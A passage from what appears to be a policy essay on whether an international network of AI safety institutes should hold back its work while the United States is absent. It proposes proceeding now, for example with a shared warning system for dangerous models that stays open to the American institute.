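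The objection to waiting is that it gives the absent state a veto. If members ask whether Washington would accept each proposal, the American government shapes the result without attending, paying or compromising. Members may also guess wrong and give up proposals it would have tolerated. And if an administration learns that others will lower their ambitions to include it, it has little reason to return on any other terms. Okolo argues that the United States has to offer poorer countries partnerships that outlast elections. Until it does, its partners have good reason not to plan around American elections.

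The objection is right about the institutes' work but less so about their labels. Calling a test "measurement" does little harm, and keeping a seat open for the United States does none. But if the members put off tests of dangerous abilities, or kept serious findings from each other to avoid embarrassing American companies, they would give up the network's purpose to preserve its membership. The WTO arrangement suggests a better method, which is to start the work now and agree in advance on what will change when the absent state returns. The institutes could, for instance, set up their own warning system for dangerous models, open it to the American institute from the first day, and promise to review its rules if the Americans join.
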